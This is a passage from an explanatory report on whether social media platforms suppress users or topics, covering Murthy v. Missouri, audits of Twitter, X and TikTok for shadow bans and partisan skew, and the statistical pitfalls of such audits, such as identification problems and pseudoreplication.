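The US Constitution's First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so users who object to a demotion must show that officials were responsible for it. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users tried to do this in *Murthy v. Missouri*, arguing that the White House, the FBI and health agencies had pushed platforms to suppress posts about Covid and elections. One of the users was Bhattacharya, whose place on the Trends Blacklist Weiss had revealed. A federal appeals court largely agreed with the plaintiffs.

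In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order against future pressure, each plaintiff had to show that a particular official would probably cause a particular platform to limit that plaintiff's speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun limiting such posts before many of the contacts took place. The dissenting justices thought that one plaintiff, a health activist whom Facebook had restricted, did have standing.

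The Court therefore never decided whether the officials had broken the law, or how much encouragement turns a company's decision into the government's. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the justices had unanimously agreed that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing speech. That principle helps only users who can link a platform's action to an official. Someone who receives a removal notice at least knows the date and the rule, but someone whose posts are quietly ranked lower may have nothing to link to any official.

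In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove Covid posts, including jokes. He called the pressure wrong but said the decisions about what to remove were Meta's. He also said Facebook had demoted the *New York Post*'s laptop story while waiting for fact-checkers, and should not have done so. Alphabet made a similar complaint about Biden's officials in September 2025. Both companies were writing to a Republican-led committee that was investigating them, so they had reason to emphasize pressure from Democrats. Zuckerberg's admission about the laptop story is more reliable because it concerned his own company's conduct.

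The Trump administration has pressed platforms as well. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Facebook had removed a group that tracked immigration agents in Chicago after her department contacted the company. Meta said the group had broken its policy against coordinated harm. Both statements may be true, so it is unclear whether Meta would have removed the group if the department had not contacted it, and the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost on the same kind of question.

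Meta could help answer this question by publishing how many posts it removes under its own rules after a government request. In 2022, BSR recommended that Meta report regularly on such requests, and Meta agreed. In December 2025, Meta was still building the systems to count them.

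## What outside measurements of suppression have found

To try to measure how often platforms limit people or subjects, outsiders have looked up accounts, counted hashtags, run searches and recorded what feeds show.

### Favouring one side and suppressing the other

A feed has limited places, so when one post gains a place, another loses it. Suppose a viewer's candidates are a left-wing post, a recipe and a right-wing post, with the scores in the first row below. A company that wanted the right-wing post to rank above the left-wing one could multiply right-wing posts' scores by 1.25 or left-wing posts' scores by 0.8.

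| | Left-wing post | Recipe | Right-wing post | Order in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | Left, recipe, right |
| Right-wing posts × 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.225 | Right, left, recipe |
| Left-wing posts × 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.18 | Recipe, right, left |

The right-wing post ranks above the left-wing one in both cases, so comparing only those two posts does not show which multiplier the company used. The recipe's rank does, because it falls to last when the company favours the right and rises to first when it penalises the left. But few outsiders know where the recipe would otherwise have ranked, so few can use this clue. "X favours the right" and "X suppresses the left" therefore usually describe the same measurement.

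### Looking up Twitter accounts

Some shadow bans are easier to test because they affect features where accounts don't compete for places. For example, searching for an account's exact name should bring it up, even if its posts are uninteresting.

For *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020), Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan used software to test more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020 for search suggestion bans, search bans and ghost bans. They started with randomly drawn accounts, famous accounts, French members of parliament and suspected bots, then added the accounts these had replied to or retweeted.

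Of the profiles around the random accounts, 2.34% had at least one ban, compared with 1.97% around the bots, 0.74% around famous accounts and 0.50% around the French politicians. Search suggestion bans were the most common, with about 41,000 cases, while fewer than 4,000 accounts had a ghost ban. Every account on the list was harder to find when the software checked it. The true number of restricted accounts could be higher, since the tests could not detect downtiering.

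Twitter had described some earlier cases as bugs. A random bug would have spread bans evenly across accounts, but the bans were clustered. Around the randomly chosen accounts, 17% of a banned user's contacts were also banned, compared with 2% of other users' contacts. Le Merrer and colleagues concluded that a bug was statistically unlikely, but they had ruled out only a bug that affects accounts at random. A faulty spam filter would also produce clusters, because people who reply to one another often post similar things.

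Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, repeatedly tested about 25,000 American accounts to see who was affected. According to a later poster, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* (Jaidka, Churina and colleagues), the project drew 30 users from each of 1,607 US counties and checked them through a public website, shadowban.eu, in six rounds between June 2020 and June 2021. The site tested for the same three bans and for a fourth, in which Twitter moved an account's replies behind a "show more replies" button.

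Shadow bans were rare. An early version of the work, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes's *An audit of Twitter’s shadowban sanctions in the United States* (2021), found that 6.2% of accounts were shadow banned at least once during the year. That is higher than the French team's figures partly because it includes hidden replies and covers several dates instead of one.

Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to have a ban, and verified accounts were less likely. Twitter was also more likely to push down replies from accounts that posted offensive tweets or tweets about politics, whether left or right. The link with politics is the closest these tests come to finding topic suppression, but political accounts may also draw more reports and blocks, which can push down their replies even without a rule about politics. The results also changed over time, with hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM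 associated with bans in 2020 but not in 2021.

Neither study supports the claim that Twitter singled out large numbers of conservatives. They also do not refute the Twitter Files, because those cases involved a few well-known people, whom a sample of ordinary users from each county would almost certainly miss. Both studies ended more than a year before Musk bought the company.

### Counting hashtags on TikTok and Instagram

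TikTok has been accused more often of suppressing subjects than of suppressing accounts. In November 2023 the company defended itself against complaints of anti-Israel bias by comparing the number of posts under various hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. A month later the Network Contagion Research Institute, a US research group, used the same method to criticise TikTok. *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) covered 60 hashtags and took the TikTok counts from the company's portal for advertisers.

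Instagram had about 2 billion users and TikTok about 1.5 billion, so the institute expected Instagram to have 1.5 to 2 times as many posts as TikTok on any subject. Hashtags about pop culture and American politics had roughly twice as many posts on Instagram, but hashtags about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government did not fit that ratio.

| Subject of the hashtags | Instagram posts for each TikTok post |
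|---|---|
| Pop culture and US politics | About 2 |
| Support for Israel | 6.2 |
| Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |

By contrast, hashtags supporting Kashmiri independence had over 600 times as many posts on TikTok. The institute saw a "strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the Chinese government's interests.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an objection that weakens much of this. The counts covered every post since each app began, and Instagram started in 2010 while TikTok launched outside China only in 2017. A subject that people argued about in 2012 would have left many posts on Instagram and none on TikTok. TikTok's users are also younger, and many were small children when Tibet was last a popular cause in the West. As evidence, the critic cited surges in American searches for Tibet in 2008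 and 2016, though Instagram did not exist in 2008, so only the later surge could have added to its count.

The age of the apps explains the gap in hashtags about Tibet better than the gap in those about Ukraine. #StandWithUkraine had the largest gap, though Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022, when both apps were already huge. Younger users might care less about the war or post about it without a hashtag, but that is a guess.

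A comparison of two platforms also cannot show which one is unusual. India banned TikTok in 2020 but allows Instagram, so Meta has more reason than ByteDance to worry about what the Indian government thinks of posts on Kashmir. Some of the gap could come from posts missing on Instagram.

A more basic weakness is that the counts measure how many videos people posted, not how many people saw them. A video that TikTok keeps out of the For You feed normally still counts under its hashtag, so demotion could shrink the totals only indirectly, by discouraging people from posting again. After the report came out, TikTok switched off the hashtag counts, which made the company look worse but did not strengthen the original evidence. The change also made the findings impossible to repeat, as the Network Contagion Research Institute complained in its next report.

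### What a search returns

Search results are closer to what users see. They can expose crude suppression, such as a popular hashtag that returns nothing. Zhang and Sastry cite an investigation by Ryan and colleagues, who reported that TikTok suppressed LGBTQ+ hashtags in more than eight languages, as well as some hashtag searches during the George Floyd protests.

For subtler cases, researchers open a new account, search for a term and sort the results. The institute's follow-up, which became Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues' *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users’ beliefs* (2025), used accounts posing as 16-year-old Americans on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Searches on subjects such as Tibet and Tiananmen Square turned up far less criticism of China on TikTok than on the other two. The researchers also found that TikTok returned more pro-China videos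 than critical ones, even though users liked and commented on the critical ones more. This weakens the explanation that TikTok's users aren't interested in critical videos. But likes depend on how many people saw a video and when, and a search engine also weighs how well a video matches the search terms.

A Polish study applied the method to TikTok alone. Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek (2026), in *Algorithm Manipulation*, worked for NASK, a state research institute that also runs much of Poland's cybersecurity. They set up accounts for Polish users under 25, which liked nothing and commented on nothing, and cleared the search history regularly. From July 16 to October 16, 2025 they searched for six terms and classified the first 20 results. XYZ's *Poland examines TikTok’s algorithm* reported these results:

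| Search | What the accounts found |
|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 59% pro-China, 1% critical |
| Tibet | 59% pro-China, 1% critical |
| Human rights in China | 35% pro-China, 34% critical |
| Taiwan | 93% neutral, about 5% critical |
| Tiananmen Square massacre | 74% about the massacre; 89% of those critical of China |
| Re-education camps in China | 89% unrelated, including travel, weight loss and recycling |

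Krzyśpiak and colleagues concluded that there were reasonable grounds to think someone may be manipulating the ranking. The results for Tiananmen Square fit poorly with that view, because TikTok's leaked 2019 rules covered the subject and no such rule can have been working in Polish searches in 2025. Krzyśpiak answered that hiding a famous massacre would be too obvious, so manipulation would concentrate on subjects Europeans know less about. TikTok replied, correctly, that a method cannot be objective if it treats both the presence and the absence of criticism as evidence of manipulation.

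Much of the "pro-China" material was also about tourism. Travel videos made up 57% of the results for Xinjiang and 63% of those for Tibet, and many looked like advertisements from Chinese companies. A search for a scenic region could return holiday videos on any app. Jakub Śliz, who heads a Polish association that fights disinformation, told XYZ that the report did not prove deliberate manipulation, because few creators make videos about the repression of Uyghurs. He still found the outcome worrying, and reasonably so, since a teenager who searches for Xinjiang learns almost nothing about the detention camps, whatever the cause.

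Researchers can upload videos themselves to distinguish suppression from a shortage of videos. *Identifying Political Manipulation Behind TikTok's Algorithm* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered trial with 200 phones and 13 short texts in Chinese, with plans to upload each text 100 times. The texts come in matched sets, such as "Falun Gong" and "Tai Chi", or "Wuhan Pneumonia" and "COVID-19". The team embeds the words so that TikTok's software can read them but viewers cannot, and counts the views after 12 hours. Viewers would have no reason to prefer one video in a set to another, so a consistent gap in views would point to the software. The trial was due to run until the end of 2026. If it finds no gap, TikTok might still limit videos whose subject is plain to viewers, for example because human moderators act on them.

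### TikTok after the change of owners

In January 2026, users began to suspect TikTok's new investors, including Oracle, of protecting President Trump, whom Oracle's Larry Ellison supports. They complained that videos were missing or throttled, including ones about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and Alex Pretti, a protester whose shooting in Minneapolis had caused an outcry. Some found that they could not send the word "Epstein" in private messages. The hashtag #TikTokCensorship spread on X, many people downloaded rival apps, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and members of the European Parliament called for investigations, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

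The study by Guinaudeau and seven other academics, which followed more than 100,000 videos, is the main evidence against the claim that the new owners imposed a broad ban on political videos. It found that posts on every subject collapsed and recovered together around the outage of January 25. The new owners took charge on January 22, so if they had imposed a ban that day, political videos should have fallen three days before the outage. The researchers found no large drop after the handover. The outage is also plausible. Good Authority noted that a severe winter storm was cutting power across the eastern United States, that three of Oracle's data centres are in its path in Ashburn, Virginia, and that other technology companies had server failures that weekend.

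The researchers could not exclude a small or selective penalty. Suppose videos that mention ICE draw 100 million views a day, of which 80 million go to videos critical of the agency. If TikTok halved the reach of one critical video in ten, the total would fall by 4 million views, or 4%. Ordinary daily news could change the total by more than that, and extra promotion for videos that support ICE could offset the whole loss. The researchers also could not examine private messages, so the complaint about the word "Epstein" remains unresolved, or test subjects outside their list of keywords.

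Its data end on January 29, too early to show what happened once the joint venture began retraining the recommender. TikTok's spokeswoman told NPR that the company had not changed its algorithm since the investors arrived. Guinaudeau replied that outsiders could not check such a statement. He thought researchers would notice if TikTok stopped showing politics altogether, but would find subtle changes nearly impossible to detect without more data.

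He and his co-authors also warned against accusing the company based on a few anecdotes. If people will believe that TikTok is helping the president no matter what the company does, its owners lose less by actually helping him. They called this the "Suspect's Dividend".

### Which party gains on TikTok

Researchers use sock-puppet audits to study what appears in individual feeds, which counts of all the videos on a subject can't show. In these audits, automated accounts behave in a controlled way and record what the platform shows them. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is the largest such audit of political content on TikTok.

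Each week from late April to early November 2024, a team at New York University Abu Dhabi set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. An account first watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days scrolling the For You feed and watching whatever came. The team chose channels with similar numbers of followers and likes for the two parties, and reset every phone before the next round. It also ran neutral control accounts in Georgia (Dolan 2026, *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*).

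The accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations, and three language models classified the political ones. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own report, states that anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw.

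To test whether Republican videos were simply more popular, the team built 48 statistical models that predicted the mix of videos from likes, comments, shares and follower counts. The real skew was well above the prediction in all of them, which rules out visible popularity as the whole cause. Audience interest could still explain the skew, since TikTok also learns from how long people watch, which outsiders cannot see. Likes also depend on the ranker, because a video collects them only after TikTok has shown it to people.

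The accounts also started out slightly different, because the Republican channels they watched belonged more often to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. TikTok may find more videos similar to lively amateur clips than to a senator's speeches. The team lost 244 of its 567 runs to problems such as dropped connections and bot detection, including several weeks of tests in Texas. Democrats held the White House in 2024, which tends to attract attacks from all sides, so some "anti-Democratic" videos about foreign policy could have come from the left.

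In a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing videos that favoured their own side, which fits the result. The skew is probably real for new accounts in that election, but the team did not test accounts that people had used for years.

Many users may see little political content. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, ran about 200 sock puppets around the same election and found that TikTok rarely showed them news or politics. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received on average fewer than 0.3 news videos and 1.6 other political videos in a session. If real people who wanted politics also got this little, TikTok may have been limiting the whole subject, whichever party a video favoured. News organisations could also be posting few videos that hold attention on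 TikTok. Ge and colleagues had no feed without the suspected limit for comparison.

### Which party gains on Twitter and X

Twitter could compare its ranked feed with a chronological one because it had kept a random group of users on the chronological feed. In a study published in 2022, its researchers and outside academics used that group, in an experiment of about 2 million people, to measure how much the ranked feed increased the reach of politicians and news sources. They defined amplification so that 0% means the same reach as in the chronological feed and 100% means twice as much. In six of the seven countries studied, the mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The study found no similar advantage for the political extremes.

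Whether a group looks suppressed in these figures depends on the baseline. Canada's Liberals look suppressed compared with the Conservatives, but Twitter amplified both parties relative to the chronological feed, and the people who lost reach were not politicians.

Right-leaning accounts still had an advantage after Musk bought Twitter. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, matching 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and left-leaning accounts reached fewer, whether the feeds belonged to Democrats, Republicans or independents.

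To find the reasons, the researchers then compared accounts with similar posting habits, verification and attention from Musk. Accounts that posted more material likely to stir up conflict gained exposure, as did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted. He had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice the number expected by chance, and 28 left-leaning accounts, about half the number expected. After the researchers accounted for all these factors, the gain for right-leaning accounts disappeared.

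After the adjustment for Musk's attention, left-leaning accounts still fared worse than neutral ones, and accounts that posted more about politics also lost exposure, whichever side they were on. The adjustment is debatable too. If Twitter was boosting its owner, as Platformer had reported and Musk denied, then part of the right's gain came from a decision inside the company, and holding his attention constant removes that part.

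The main evidence for 2024 comes from Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 sock-puppet accounts on X during the presidential campaign. Left- and right-leaning accounts both saw more posts from their own side than from the other. But right-leaning authors gained the most among posts from strangers, according to the summary by Efstratiou and colleagues, and the default feed of new accounts leaned right. An experiment by Gauthier and colleagues in the summer of 2023 also found more conservative posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

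### Claims the measurements support

| Claim | Platform and period | How well the measurements support it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter hid accounts from search or suggestions without telling them | Twitter, 2020–21 | Well, but it happened to a small percentage of accounts |
| Twitter aimed such bans at one political side | Twitter, 2020–21 | Not supported for ordinary users; untested for famous ones |
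| The ranked feed gave the right more exposure than the left | Twitter in 2020 and 2023, X in 2024 | Well; provocative posts and Musk's attention explain much of the gap in 2023 |
| TikTok showed new Republican accounts more of their own side than it showed Democratic ones | TikTok, April to November 2024 | Fairly well, from one large study |
| TikTok limits criticism of China | TikTok, 2023–25 | Weakly; criticism is scarce in searches for Tibet and Xinjiang, but easy to find for Tiananmen Square |
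| TikTok's new US owners broadly suppressed political videos | TikTok, January 2026 | Contradicted; a small or one-sided limit remains possible |

None of these measurements establishes intent. The skew toward the right on X could arise because someone at the company wanted it, because the formula rewards replies and right-wing posts drew more of them, or because more people on the right were posting, and all three would put the same posts in a viewer's feed. In Twitter's own study, researchers who could read the code and assign feeds at random still did not establish why the right had gained more. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that TikTok tilted its feed on purpose.

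An even result would not prove good faith either. A company could quietly promote the party whose posts were less popular and end up with a feed that looked balanced.

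## Why suppression is hard to detect from outside

To tell whether a difference in exposure is due to suppression, researchers need to know how many people would have seen the posts without a penalty. Platforms don't publish that number, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### One view count, several unknowns

A video's view count is roughly the product of three quantities:

views = A × s × q

A is the number of people for whom the ranker considers the video. It depends on the author's following and language, and on how many people open the app while the video is new. s is the share of those people whose feeds would include the video based on the ranker's predictions alone, which depend mostly on their interests. q is the share of those showings that remains after any penalty, so it is 1 when there is no penalty. An outsider sees only the product of A, s and q.

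The swimming teacher's usual 2,000 views might come from 20,000 people, a share of 0.10 and no penalty. Her pool video could fall to 300 views in several ways:

| Explanation | A | s | q | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers find council budgets dull | 20,000 | 0.015 | 1 | 300 |
| She posted during a football final | 3,000 | 0.10 | 1 | 300 |
| The platform limits local politics | 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 300 |
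| A little of each | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 300 |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. All four explanations predict the same 300 views, so a more exact count would not show which is correct. To isolate q, researchers need another video with the same A and s but no penalty. In most tests for suppression, they try to find or make such a video.

Even a video's total view count can be wrong. During TikTok's outage in January 2026, some creators temporarily saw zero views on videos that people had watched, according to the Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026).

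### How people diagnose their own shadow bans

Nicholas (2022), in *Shadowbanning*, reported that nearly one in ten American social media users believed a platform had shadow banned them. The reasons they most often gave were their political views (39%) and their social beliefs (29%). He drew on a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, which questioned 1,205 people, including 274 who thought it had happened to them, according to Rekdal, in *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?*

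In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022), people who suspected a shadowban in the past year could choose up to two answers about what first made them suspicious. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) report in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* that the most common answers were a drop in engagement (44%) and checking from a second account (42%). Because so few people answered, the two are effectively tied.

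A drop in engagement is weak evidence of suppression because videos often do badly without being demoted. Suppose a platform demotes 20 of every 1,000 videos, and all 20 fall far below their authors' usual numbers. If one in ten of the other 980 does equally badly by chance, 98 more videos will show the same fall. The platform will have demoted only 20 of the 118 videos with a sharp drop, or 17%.

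A drop in views after a change of subject is more suggestive of suppression, but it can have other explanations. Rekdal repeats the story of a TikTok user who posted videos of Black Lives Matter protests, then went back to their normal content and saw their views fall from thousands or even hundreds of thousands to barely 1,000. TikTok might have penalized the account, or it might have started showing the user's videos to people who wanted protest videos and scrolled past everything else.

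Users can check their suspicions on Reddit, a network of discussion forums that puts whole accounts under ghost bans. One of its forums has a bot that tells anyone who posts there whether they are banned. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 such posts over a decade and found that 96.6% came from people who were not banned. The researchers also asked 500 of the forum's users why they had suspected a ban, and the most common answer, from 16%, was less engagement than expected.

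The 96.6% figure overstates how often people were wrong about moderation in general, because Reddit also hides single posts without telling their authors and some people may have posted in the forum out of curiosity. It does not measure demotion.

For the kinds of bans that Le Merrer and colleagues studied on Twitter, checking from a second account works better than watching engagement numbers, because an account either appears in search or does not. But the check does not show why an account is missing. Nicholas reports that when several prominent Republicans disappeared from Twitter's search suggestions, Twitter blamed a bug that had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts across the political spectrum.

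People who check whether a post is visible from a second account usually use a friend's, which can mislead them. Rekdal writes that Facebook can leave a blocked post visible to its author's direct connections, so the friend sees it and wrongly concludes that it isn't blocked. If the friend scrolls a feed instead of searching for the post, not finding it is very weak evidence of suppression, because most posts don't appear in most people's feeds.

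### Hourly readings from 67 TikTok accounts

Researchers can compare many accounts at once, which should average out the luck of individual videos. Hazem Ibrahim and Tewoflos Girmay tried this in April 2026 and showed how easily such a comparison goes wrong.

The study covered 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects: immigration enforcement by ICE, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. The accounts had from about 2,500 to 22 million followers. For 26 days, software read the public counters on their recent videos every hour, producing 556,946 readings of 2,753 videos. Three language models then voted on which videos were about the three subjects, and the 940 they picked accounted for 173,050 of the readings.

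Ibrahim and Girmay measured reach as views per 1,000 followers. They first pooled all the readings, as many audits do, and compared pro-Israel accounts with pro-Palestinian ones. The pro-Israel accounts appeared to get more reach, with a p-value of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if only chance separated the two groups, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant.

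They then gave each account a single value, the median of its videos' highest reach, and compared accounts instead of readings. The gaps disappeared.

| Subject | Accounts on each side | p-value, counting every reading | p-value, counting every video | p-value, counting every account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 17 and 14 | Too small for the software to represent | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.71 |
| Israel and Palestine | 13 and 12 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.81 |

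For ICE, the accounts posted only 21 usable videos, too few to support any conclusion.

### Why 173,050 readings amount to about 960 videos

Pooling counts each reading as new evidence, but a video with 50,000 views at noon will have about 50,000 at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost nothing. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. It is like measuring two people's heights a thousand times each and concluding from the 2,000 measurements that people in one's home town are taller than people in the other's.

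The error depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of all the variation that lies between videos rather than between readings of the same video. In this study it was 0.98. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of readings per video, which is 173,050 ÷ 940, or about 184. The design effect is therefore 1 + 183 × 0.98, or about 180. Dividing 173,050 by 180 gives about 960, so the readings are equivalent to about 960 independent ones, only slightly more than one per video. Reading the counters every minute would not have helped, because with a correlation of 0.98, even an unlimited number of readings of one video is equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.98, or 1.02, independent observations.

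Ignoring a design effect of 180 makes the margin of error too small by a factor of √180, or about 13. An unremarkable gap of 1.5 standard errors (p = 0.13) then looks like a gap of 20 standard errors (p ≈ 10⁻⁸⁹).

Counting videos instead of readings only partly solves the problem, because videos from one account share its style, its followers and its standing in the ranking system. Half the accounts had five or fewer videos on a subject, but one had 164. Only two of the sides in the study had that many videos in total (246 against Trump and 305 for Palestine), so that account supplied more than half of its side's videos. If its videos had done poorly for a month, a comparison of videos would have made the whole side look suppressed.

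The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one independent observation. In this study it should be the account, because the researchers sampled accounts and assigned each one to a side.

Ibrahim and Girmay checked this by randomly assigning accounts to sides 3,000 times, so that no real difference between the sides could exist, and counting how often each test still found one. A sound test should find a false difference about 5% of the time. The test that compared accounts did so 4% of the time, and the pooled test did so 95% of the time.

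Other published comparisons have the same flaw. According to Ibrahim and Girmay, a peer-reviewed study by Yarchi and Boxman-Shabtai compared 318 TikTok videos from the Israeli-Palestinian fighting of May 2021 as if each were independent, although the two sides' average follower counts differed about tenfold.

### Size, age and language

Correct counting would not have been enough if the two sides differed in ways unrelated to their opinions, and they did.

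Measuring views per follower can make accounts with more followers look suppressed even when their videos get as many views. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 274,000 followers, compared with 75,000 for the typical pro-Israel account, but on this subject accounts with more followers hardly got more views. If a typical video on each side got 50,000 views, the pro-Israel video would get 667 views per 1,000 followers and the pro-Palestinian one 182.

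The videos also differed in age. The typical pro-Israel video was 128 hours old when the software first read it, while the typical pro-Palestinian one was less than an hour old. Pooling the readings therefore meant comparing videos that had collected views for five days with videos that had just appeared.

Language is harder to separate from viewpoint. The pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic and the pro-Israel accounts almost never did, so a penalty on Arabic, a smaller audience for Arabic or a penalty on pro-Palestinian views could each produce the same gap. Ibrahim and Girmay repeated the comparison with English videos only. The pro-Palestinian accounts did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.42).

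### What the result leaves open

Ibrahim and Girmay report no evidence of moderate or large suppression. They measured gaps in reach with Cliff's δ, which compares every account on one side with every account on the other. It equals the share of pairs in which the first side's account has more reach, minus the share in which the second side's does. A δ of 0 means that neither side tends to have more reach, and a δ of 0.5 means that one side has more reach in 75% of the pairs.

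On both Trump and Israel-Palestine, δ was below 0.1, but the 95% confidence intervals ran up to about 0.5 in favour of the pro-Trump and pro-Israel accounts, so a serious penalty on the opposing accounts remains possible. If one in six accounts naturally gets more than 4.5 times the typical reach, and TikTok halved the reach of every account on one side, δ would be only about 0.26. A study with 12 or 13 accounts a side would have about a one in five chance of detecting that difference. Raising the chance to four in five would take nearly 80 accounts a side, and more readings from the same accounts would not be enough.

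Another of the study's analyses is less reassuring than its headline finding. The researchers compared individual videos, adjusting for followers and age and allowing for similarities among videos from the same account. They estimated that pro-Trump videos peaked at about 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6. A test better suited to so few accounts gave a p-value of 0.22, so the result is not evidence of suppression, but it is little evidence of equal treatment either.

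The study was also not designed to find penalties on single posts. Suppose an account's five videos get 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 views per 1,000 followers, and TikTok cuts the most-viewed one to 5. The account's median falls only from 100 to 90. Because the study compared opponents on the same subject, it could not detect a limit on the whole subject, which would reduce both sides' views alike.

The public counters show worldwide totals, so they could hide a penalty that applied only in the United States, where the new joint venture controls moderation. If 40% of a video's views came from Americans and the venture halved those views, the total would fall by only 20%.

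The only clear difference was in how viewers reacted. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos drew more likes, shares and saves per view than those on the other side (δ of 0.51 and 0.64), though not many more comments. Ibrahim and Girmay think this fits an enthusiastic audience better than suppression, but accept that it does not rule suppression out. If a platform stopped recommending videos to strangers, mostly followers would see them, and followers tend to like what they see, so the higher rate of likes could itself result from suppression.

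### What each method can show

Outsiders can look for suppression without a platform's source code by checking public counters, recording what particular people or test accounts see, or changing what those people or accounts see.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Public counters | Large falls across a subject, or large gaps between similar accounts | Who saw a post, or whether low interest or a penalty explains a low total |
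| Sock puppets | Whether accounts with different viewing habits get different feeds | What people with years of history see, or what happened to a single post |
| Donated data | Whether a kind of post became rarer in volunteers' feeds after a certain date | Posts the platform withheld, or the feeds of people who did not volunteer |
| Browser extensions | How a person's ranked feed differs from their chronological one, and what happens when researchers reorder it | What people see in phone apps, or why a post is missing |
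| Randomised tests inside the platform | How many views a particular rule removes | Rules the company chooses not to test, or results it does not publish |

With sock puppets, researchers can make two accounts identical except for the videos they watch, but they can track only broad categories of posts this way. Suppose an app has 500,000 users in the teacher's region and her video would normally reach 2,000 of them, or one in 250. Researchers with 200 sock puppets would miss it 45% of the time. If a penalty cut its reach to 300, they would miss it 89% of the time, so failing to find the video would be only weak evidence of a penalty.

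Audit findings can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies, which took five months and about nine person-months of work, and found that the situation had changed significantly in three years. The researchers also obtained TikTok's records under European data protection law and saw signs that its recommender may ignore explicit actions, such as likes, in some test set-ups. An audit that relied on those actions to make its accounts differ might have been comparing accounts that TikTok treated as the same.

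*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) proposes observing how platforms respond to real users instead. People can donate their own records, as researchers who studied TikTok's January outage asked Good Authority readers to do. Those records could test the complaint that political videos had become rarer. However, people who already suspect censorship are probably the most eager to donate, and a record of what someone saw does not show what the platform kept from them. Browser extensions also miss what the platform withheld, but they let researchers assign feeds at random, as in the experiments on X.

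Comparing users who chose different settings can be a poor substitute for an experiment. People choose the settings that suit them, so those who choose a setting differ from those who don't. Milli and Belli (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, made four such comparisons at Twitter and checked them against randomised experiments on the same kinds of users. The estimates based on users' own choices performed poorly in all four.

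A platform could solve the identification problem directly by switching off its limit on local politics for a random half of the people it might show the pool video to. The video, its language, the hour and the mix of interests would be the same in both halves, so A and s would match and only q would differ. If 1,000 people watched the video in the half without the limit and 150 watched it in the other, the limit would have caused the gap.

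*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, in which a filter made offensive content less visible without changing how people behaved. The paper also cites an earlier study at Facebook, in which removing comments and notifying the people who wrote them made those people less likely to post similar ones, while quietly filtering comments had no significant effect. People may not have reacted to the filters because they did not notice them.

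But outsiders rarely see such tests. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes the experiments that platforms run on themselves as typically undisclosed and impossible to reproduce, and their collaborations with academics as rare and highly selective. Without permission, outsiders can randomise only what they upload, as in the trial with 200 phones and matched Chinese texts. That trial tests how TikTok treats the researchers' own videos, posted from new accounts with no following, so the results may not apply to an established creator.

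### Five rules for an audit

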